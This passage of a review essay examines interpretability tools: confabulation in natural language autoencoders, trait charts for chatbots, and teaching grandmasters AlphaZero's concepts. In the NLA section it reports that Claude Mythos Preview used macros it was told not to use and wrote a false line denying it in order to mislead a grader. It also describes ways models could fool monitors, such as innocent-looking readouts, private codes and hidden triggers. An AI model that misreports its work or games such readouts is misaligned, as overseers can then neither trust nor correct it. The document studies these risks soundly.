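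Rewording a true explanation therefore hurt reconstruction more than making it false. A human reader would be in a worse position than the reconstructor in this test, because the reader can't compare the explanation with the true activation. The experiment tested only one small model and only claims about the conversation, which are the easiest to check. It still shows that a good reconstruction score is almost no evidence that any particular detail in an explanation is true.

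Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar conclusion by changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the method often missed information known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the general topic.

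*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports the most extreme result. The researchers first trained an NLA on entirely implausible statements instead of sensible ones. After further training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary NLA.

### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations often contain false claims about the text the model has read. One explanation for a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true, so the researchers looked for recurring themes when reading explanations. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference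 was too inconsistent to identify which claims were false.

The proportion of false claims stayed about the same during Anthropic's training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. For each one, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. Some of the unsupported claims may still correctly describe what the model was computing, which can't be checked against the text.

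The same explanations were still informative. Using only an explanation, another language model could pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time, which corresponds to about 3 bits of information. But for a text about a singer whose stage name was Jonn Hart, one explanation gave three different "real" names, all wrong. A reader would learn that the text was about someone's real name but would be badly misled about what that name was.

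Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, an explanation that narrows this to east or west supplies one bit of information. But the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer earns no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If that copy suggests either north or east, the explanation helps by ruling out north. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth in unsupported claims, although it still doesn't reward truth directly.

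Denamganaï suggests training NLAs to distinguish true explanations from close but false alternatives. Dingeto would instead train the target model so that a simple probe can read chosen facts from its activations. People could then check an explanation against the probe. In a small model, Dingeto inserted false claims into explanations while keeping the reconstruction score high, and the probe still ranked true claims above false ones about 95% of the time. But developers would have to decide in advance which facts to make readable, and they might not include a hidden motive.

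### A private code

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that the reconstructor can decode but human readers can't. For example, "mirror" might come to mean that a story takes place at night. The reconstruction would be good, but a reader would think the activation represented a mirror.

Dingeto designed an artificial task in which he knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five standard runs, the NLA made false statements that its reconstructor relied on. When he substituted a reconstructor that had not been trained on the NLA's explanations, most of the false statements stopped helping, while the true ones remained useful.

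The NLAs released so far show little sign of such a code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, rearranged their parts and translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï also found only a small error for paraphrases. Dubach credits the penalty that keeps the verbalizer near its original style, and warns that an NLA trained without it might behave differently. Anthropic's researchers expect that a code would probably emerge with enough training. Testing each new NLA with paraphrases and an independent reconstructor would be a sensible precaution.

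### Why fluent explanations are persuasive

The explanations sound like thoughts partly because of the examples used in training. The researchers asked Opus 4.5 to imagine a model's thinking when it wrote the first examples, and the style persisted. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to turn "Claude's thoughts into text", and some news reports went further, saying the tool reveals what AI models really think. The technical paper is more careful and recommends checking explanations by other methods.

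People can also explain themselves fluently but wrongly. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers secretly swapped the photographs, then asked participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Little in their wording showed the mistake, and the researchers could identify it only because they had recorded the original choice.

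There is often no such record for a model's hidden aims. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without macros (shortcuts that run stored commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Anyone could see the false line. The explanations described it as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. That motive is plausible, but a reader can't check it against the program. Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice to confirm explanations independently is therefore hardest to follow in the cases where people most need the tool.

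One practical test of explanations is whether they help someone predict what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a predictor reads a transcript and estimates how a change to it would affect the model's behaviour. The predictor can consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cites a finding that tools of this kind added nothing to such predictions beyond what the model's written reasoning provided. It also found that reconstructing activations better doesn't necessarily mean reconstructing behaviour better. NLAs may still be useful for suggesting ideas that nobody would otherwise have thought to test, as they did with the Russian answers.

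### A minute of reading per activation

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. At four characters a token, that is about 2,000 characters, or roughly a minute of reading at the speed Zheng and Meister estimate. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens, which would take about a week of nonstop reading. AI agents can search or summarize the explanations, but their summaries might introduce further errors. Anthropic considers the method too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, so auditors have to choose which parts of a transcript to examine. Training an NLA also takes a lot of computing. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

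An NLA reads only one layer, and some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model might react to a secret trigger phrase without being able to describe it. Finding no suspicious explanations is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

Outsiders can try the method for free on Neuronpedia, which offers NLAs for two open models and lets each user request up to 120 explanations an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). As with the Jacobian lens, outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude.

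Dubach is most concerned that a model rewarded for innocent-looking readouts might learn to produce them without behaving any better, which is also a risk with the Jacobian lens. The target model is frozen while the NLA learns, so for now it can't adapt to being read. He suggests that companies buying an AI model ask whether the developer has ever used such explanations as a training signal.

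## Showing a chatbot's internal traits to ordinary users

Someone chatting with a companion bot needs a display they can take in at a glance, but a natural language autoencoder's account of a single activation takes about a minute to read. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, at the MIT Media Lab, built a chart that shows a chatbot's scores on traits such as empathy and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In *Neural Transparency* (2025), they gave it to people who were designing their own chatbot. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), they tested a version that changes during a conversation.

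### From an activation to a trait score

Each trait has its own direction in the model's activations. To find it, the researchers make the model behave in two opposite ways. For empathy, they instruct it either to respond with compassion or to stick to facts and dismiss the person's feelings. They use five such pairs of instructions with 40 questions (for example, how to support a friend who has just lost their job), which gives 400 replies. A second language model removes replies that don't display the intended trait. The researchers then average the activations over each group of replies and subtract one average from the other to get the trait's direction, v.

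To score the chatbot, they take the activation a at the last token before the reply and compute

s = a · v / ‖v‖².

This is the activation's projection on the trait's direction, measured in multiples of v's length (‖v‖² is v · v). Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (2, 3) for empathetic replies and (−1, −1) for cold ones. Then v = (3, 4) and ‖v‖² = 9 + 16 = 25. An activation of (3, 1) scores (3 × 3 + 1 × 4)/25 = 0.52. Dividing by ‖v‖² puts the two groups' average scores 1 apart for every trait.

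The researchers then divide each positive score by the highest one they could produce with extreme prompts, and each negative score by the lowest. If the highest were 1.3, the chart would show this chatbot as 40% empathetic. (The formula in *Neural Transparency* divides by ‖v‖ instead of ‖v‖², but the rescaling cancels the difference.)

The chart, called a sunburst, is a ring of wedges, with one wedge for each trait and another for its opposite. A longer wedge means a higher score. Desirable traits have a green background, harmful traits a red one, and stylistic traits a grey one. The chart shows six scores, each a whole percentage from −100 to 100. Together they carry at most 46 bits, so the chart leaves out nearly everything in the activation.

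### More trust, but the same designs

In the design study, 80 people recruited online wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot, then had ten minutes to talk to it and revise it. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. Before chatting, everyone predicted how strongly their chatbot would display each trait. Then 42 of them saw the chart, and the other 38 saw only a list of definitions.

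The predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of 15 traits, counting opposites such as "honest" and "sycophantic" separately. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and serious. Chatbots that people expected to be more empathetic did tend to score higher on empathy, but people mostly misjudged how strong the traits were. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that part of this error may come from converting people's ratings to the chart's scale.

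Some of the scores were also unreliable. The researchers checked them with instructions that asked for each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five of the eight pairs of opposites, but only about 56% for sycophancy and encouragement. For hallucination (making things up), it explained only 34%, so a user who disagreed with the chart about that trait may well have been right.

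People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, and most wanted to use it again. But they revised their instructions no more often than people without it, ended up with similar chatbots and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. The chart did help one participant, who had asked for honesty, saw that it had little weight on the chart, and then caught the chatbot presenting false information.

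After chatting, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more than people who hadn't (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7). The researchers conclude that the chart increased trust, but the evidence is thin. The chart group had reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust over the session didn't differ significantly between the groups. Of ten questionnaire comparisons, only trust after the chat reached statistical significance, and ten independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about 40% of the time. The researchers didn't ask people to predict the traits again after seeing the chart, so the study couldn't detect an improvement in their judgement.

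### A chart that follows the conversation

The later study did test judgement. It used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. Each of the 246 participants had two ten-minute conversations, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a bolder chatbot willing to play any character. Nobody saw a chart in the first conversation. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three displays:

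- a list of the traits and their definitions, with no scores (81 people)
- a static chart based only on the chatbot's instructions (85 people)
- a chart that updated after every message, with a graph of how a trait had changed and a notice of the largest swing (80 people)

Participants rated the chatbot on all six traits before and after each conversation. The researchers put the ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 and measured each person's error as the root-mean-square difference between their six ratings and the chatbot's scores, so someone who was off by 0.5 on every trait would have an error of 0.5. Without a chart, average errors were around 0.6 before the conversation and slightly higher after it.

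Both charts helped. After the second conversation, the average error of people who had seen either one was 0.36 standard deviations lower than that of people who hadn't (d = −0.36), a modest improvement. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one with a chart would have the smaller error about 60% of the time. The effect was larger before the conversation (d = −0.49), but at that point people could read the scores off the chart while filling in the form.

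Ratings were closer to the chatbot's average scores over the whole conversation with the updating chart than with the static one (d = −0.32). This was the study's main measure. The updating chart had no significant advantage when ratings were compared with the final scores. The charts helped most with the role-playing chatbot, whose traits shifted more from message to message.

People without a chart became more confident over the study. On a seven-point scale, their belief that they could predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 and their trust by 0.27, although their judgements were no better. Confidence didn't rise among people with a chart. The charts seem to have stopped overconfidence from growing, which is a more precise description than Karny and colleagues' statement that the charts tempered it.

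In the design study, people trusted the chatbot more when they had a chart, but in this study trust rose only among people without one. Researchers therefore can't use trust as a measure of accuracy and have to measure the two separately. Karny and colleagues also cite an experiment in which even unfaithful explanations made people trust an AI system more. To test whether the chart's content affects trust, researchers could show another group a chart of made-up scores. If that group trusted the chatbot as much as people shown real scores, the trust would come from having a chart and not from the information in it.

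### Are the scores right?

This study measures a participant's error as the gap between their rating and the same scores that the chart displays. Seeing the chart could therefore reduce the error whether or not the scores are accurate, just as watching a thermometer all day helps someone estimate its average reading even if it is five degrees off. Karny and colleagues answer that people couldn't just copy the chart, because they had to combine its readings over a whole conversation. It's fair to say that this took effort, but the scores could still misdescribe the chatbot's behaviour.

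To validate the scores, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude write 100 sets of instructions for each trait, calling for it at levels from 1 to 10. The requested level explained at least 90% of the variation in the scores. Three people rated a sample of the instructions, and their ratings were within about a point of the intended level on average. The scores therefore track what someone has told the chatbot to be like, but its behavior may differ, and no independent judges rated its replies in the participants' conversations.

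Another test used messages designed to elicit each trait. The empathy messages raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66, but the sycophancy messages raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages failed to make the model flatter the user, or the score barely registered the flattery. In the second case, the chart would give users almost no warning of flattery.

The zero point is also doubtful. In the two-number example, the average empathetic reply scores 0.72 and the average cold one −0.28, so the midpoint is 0.22. An activation that scores 0.1 is closer to the cold average, yet the chart would label it slightly empathetic. The validation couldn't detect such an offset, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the percentage of explained variation unchanged.

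One participant, who asked for advice on making friends, ignored the chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating. The chatbot's empathy score had been negative on every turn, so the study counts this rating as a very large error. But if the replies really were kind, the score may have been wrong. In another conversation, the score matched the participant's impression. The participant found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", and its current empathy score had fallen to −0.65. The participant couldn't see that score, only a static chart that showed a mildly empathetic chatbot. Having outsiders rate the replies would show which kind of case is more common.

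Users would have to trust that a company's chart is accurate. Karny and colleagues warn that a chatbot provider could quietly lower the displayed level of sycophancy to make its product look more honest.

### Correcting the chatbot's picture of the user

TalkTuner, a dashboard that Yida Chen and colleagues built in 2024, displays a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, whereas the MIT charts describe the chatbot itself. It gets these estimates from linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. The estimates can change with very little evidence. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, "Hi, how are you?" might be enough to move the age estimate from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might move it to "older adult".

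Users can also change the estimates, and the chatbot then answers as if the new ones were true. Choosing one of four age groups conveys at most 2 bits, but it can affect every later answer.

TalkTuner's readouts are easier to check than an empathy score because users know their own age and education. A correct guess doesn't prove that the chatbot uses it, but the user can test this by changing the estimate, asking the same question again and comparing the answers. In Chen and colleagues' user study, people said the dashboard helped them notice biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control. Those are opinions, and a sense of control can be mistaken, but the same comparison would test it directly.

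### Tools for looking further inside

Two other tools let non-experts explore a model's workings in more detail. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that pairs three kinds of expert chart with explanations by a second AI model. Eidt and Feldhus tested it on 18 computer science students. Novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 98% for intermediate users and 100% for experts, and scores did not correlate significantly with prior experience. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the explanations help novices catch up. But the high scores may just mean the questions were easy, and no group saw the charts without the explanations.

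ELIA also checks its explanations by splitting them into separate claims and comparing each with the data behind the chart. Between 87% and 100% of the claims passed, depending on the type of chart, but some passed too easily. In one example, the checker accepted a statement about what the model's early layers do partly because it matched "a well-established general principle", even though a general principle doesn't show what this model did with this prompt.

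*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets people run their own experiments. It shows the logit lens's words in a grid of layers and tokens, and users can copy an activation from one prompt to another by dragging its cell between the two grids. For example, the model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". After the user copies in an activation from the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris". Users can thus test whether the model relies on an activation, as researchers do with their swaps.

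Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that teaches how a transformer is built. They randomly assigned 61 people without a background in AI to one or the other:

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
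| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

PatchLens users experimented far more and found the work less demanding than the other participants did, but there is no sign that they learned more. They answered fewer questions correctly, though the difference could be due to chance, and one question used a term that only Transformer Explainer taught. They still rated their understanding about as highly as the others did. One of their weakest topics was the difference between a model being confident and being correct, which matters a great deal to anyone reading a grid of probabilities.

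A single swap can also mislead. If moving one activation turns "Rome" into "Paris", that doesn't prove that the model stores the city only there, or that the same spot matters in other sentences. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment across many layers and prompts. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that a tool for beginners should state each experiment's limits right next to its result, and admit that PatchLens only partly does so.

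## Teaching grandmasters what a chess program knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people ideas from an AI model that they could use later, without a chart or word list in front of them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they extracted ideas from the activations of a chess program, taught them to four grandmasters and tested whether the players could use them in positions they hadn't seen.

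AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates how good a position is, with a search that plays out possible continuations. It plays much better than any person, but someone who consults a chess engine normally learns only which move it recommends. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had shown that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's activations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have.

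### Finding a concept nobody has named

The MIT researchers found their empathy direction by comparing replies they knew were warm or cold. Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with those it rejected. They searched its games for positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. A disagreement suggested that finding the best move depended on something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

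For each position, the researchers recorded the activations after every move of the chosen line and of a rejected one. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ (the sum of the absolute values of its numbers) that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected line. The concept therefore has to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected one after every move. The two sides also have to differ by some margin, because otherwise v = 0 would satisfy every condition. Keeping the sum small pushes most of the numbers in v to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

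Suppose activations had only two numbers. The chosen line gives (4, 1) after the first move and (5, 3) after the second, while the rejected line gives (1, 2) and then (2, 1). The direction (1, 0) works because the chosen line has the larger projection after both moves, 4 against 1 and then 5 against 2. The direction (0, 1) fails at the first move, where the chosen line projects to 1 and the rejected line to 2. The researchers also added lines that go wrong a few moves later, since each extra comparison rules out more directions. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

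Each activation in the two layers the researchers used consists of 16,384 numbers. They chose these layers because activations from AlphaZero's games vary along more independent directions than activations from grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer, 6,771 against 6,544 in the other). The differences are only 3% to 5%, but they suggest that the network represents something that human games lack.

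### Teachability and novelty

Many of the resulting vectors fit only a single position or repeat what players already know. Schut and colleagues therefore checked whether another network could learn each concept from examples. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest.

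A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less on the concept's positions. Fifty passes through a small set of well-chosen examples brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The novelty filter compares two sets of building blocks, one from human games and one from AlphaZero's. The researchers rebuild v as closely as they can from k vectors of each set and compute

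novelty = (error with human vectors) − (error with AlphaZero vectors),

where each error is the squared distance between v and its reconstruction. If the errors were 0.5 and 0.3, the score would be 0.2. They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

An idea can pass the novelty filter even if some humans know it, because a player may understand a plan that rarely comes up in games. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, which favors building blocks from those games.

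### A detour for a bishop

The researchers turned a concept into puzzles by finding other positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line scores higher along the concept's direction than a line it rejected. The solution to each puzzle is AlphaZero's move.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster who tried it brought White's bishop straight to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The detour gives Black an extra pawn move.

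An extra move is usually an advantage, but Black's extra pawn move to h6 weakens the king's position. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White then continues developing and has the better position. If the pawn hadn't moved to h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

In a quite different-looking puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn near White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They also mapped how the concept's vector relates to those of known concepts, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

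The players therefore received only positions and AlphaZero's continuations, without a name or definition. Unlike a natural language autoencoder's explanation, a worked example can't include an invented motive. But the player has to infer the general idea and may infer the wrong one.

### Before and after

All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. Each was given puzzles on a different set of three or four concepts. They first attempted four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new ones. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

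| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6%, which would be correct if the second test had also had 16 puzzles.) Overall, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards. On the concept with the bishop's detour, one player solved none of four puzzles before and two of four afterwards.

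The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". One said the positions were "very complicated" and that it was hard to understand what to do. A player who had seen the solution still described one plan as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

### What else could explain the improvement?

Four players are too few for firm conclusions, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, rather than about seven. The evidence is weaker still if we count only whether scores rose or fell. If the ten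 scores that changed were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, would happen about 11% of the time.

Even if the improvement is real, the players may have learned something other than the concepts. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, they knew that the natural move was often wrong and could look for stranger ones. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that top players look for non-obvious ideas anyway. That argument is only partly convincing, because these players had missed three-quarters of the puzzles in the first test, so learning what kind of answer to expect could have helped them a lot.

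The paper describes no control group of players. The right comparison would be grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, the same control the researchers used for the student network. AlphaZero isn't public, but the researchers have published the puzzles, so someone else could run this experiment with more players. Retesting the players some weeks later would also show whether they remembered the ideas.

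### An hour with the solutions

According to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, the players worked at home, with two hours for each test and one hour to study the solutions. That hour gave most of them about five minutes per solution.

These times give a rough estimate of the rate. If a position has 32 legal moves, naming one conveys at most 5 bits. The players solved 11 more puzzles in the second test, a gain of up to 55 bits from four player-hours of study, or about 0.004 bits per second. This overstates the gain on the test, since a grandmaster can rule out most legal moves without help, but it understates what the players learned if they can use the ideas in future games. Even this rough estimate shows that the display wasn't the bottleneck, because a continuation of 12 moves holds at most 60 bits by the same count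 and would take about six seconds to read at Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second.

Players spend the rest of the five minutes trying to understand the moves. They have to calculate several alternatives to work out why the natural move fails, then compare the position with others, guess what the solutions share and decide where the idea stops working. They also have to overcome habits that normally serve them well, such as protecting the king and not giving up a queen for lesser pieces. An implant that delivered the moves instantly would save a few seconds of the five minutes. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, which would slow down the display but might well speed up learning.

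### Lessons for non-experts

Ordinary people can quickly learn a machine's strategy if it is simple enough. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) gave 1,155 people a game in which they collected points by making ten moves through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid such losses, but a machine player found the strategy by practising on 1,000 networks in five minutes, while people managed about six in that time.

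The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three players in the first generation were machines. Everyone in later generations chose a player from the previous generation, watched and copied that player's moves, and then solved new networks. In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 groups with machines, at least one person in the second generation learned it, and in nine groups it lasted until the final generation. In each later generation of these groups, about 30% to 50% of people could describe it in writing.

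This is much stronger evidence of learning than the chess study provides, because it has a proper comparison group and far more participants. But people learned from the machine's moves, not from its activations, and the whole strategy can be stated in one sentence. In the first generation after the machines, 90% of players chose a machine as their teacher based on its score. That worked because the score measured exactly what they wanted. Where a score can be gamed, people who choose this way could just as readily learn a bad habit from the highest-scoring machine.

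Concepts from a network's activations can have hidden limits too. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a model that plays standard chess at grandmaster level but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Schut and colleagues studied only standard chess, so it is unclear how far AlphaZero's concepts would carry over to Chess960. Zhou, Tang and colleagues extracted patterns of interacting stones from a Go program's position-judging network in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023). They also wanted people to learn from the results, and they looked for mathematical support because an intuitively appealing explanation can be wrong.

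### Putting a chess engine's preference into words

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tried to supply the verbal explanations that the grandmasters didn't get. They asked language models why Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, prefers one move to another. The model had to state its reason as a short program that returns "true" for positions reached after the better move and "false" for those reached after the worse one. The researchers then tested the program on new positions, including near misses, in which the player starts with the better move but later loses the advantage.

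Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored only 3.1% when asked directly. The score is strict because it is the lowest of three accuracies (on good positions, bad positions and near misses). The models' explanations often relied on details such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which was true of the good positions but also of the near misses. Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, first has a model build a collection of ideas that distinguish winning from losing positions in a set of 200,000, then picks those that fit the move in question. This raised Claude Fable 5's score to 29.6%, the highest of the eight models tested. But flipping a coin for each position would score about 35% on average, so even the best explanations were unreliable.

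Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The margin of error, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes an even split, so they may have had no real preference. The players only judged the explanations, so the result doesn't show that reading them would improve anyone's play. The explanations also come from the positions an engine prefers, so they may not match how the engine reached its decision.

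The near misses could help teach by example. The grandmasters saw positions where AlphaZero's plan worked. A matching position without the pawn on h6, where giving up the queen loses, would have shown them why the bishop's detour mattered.
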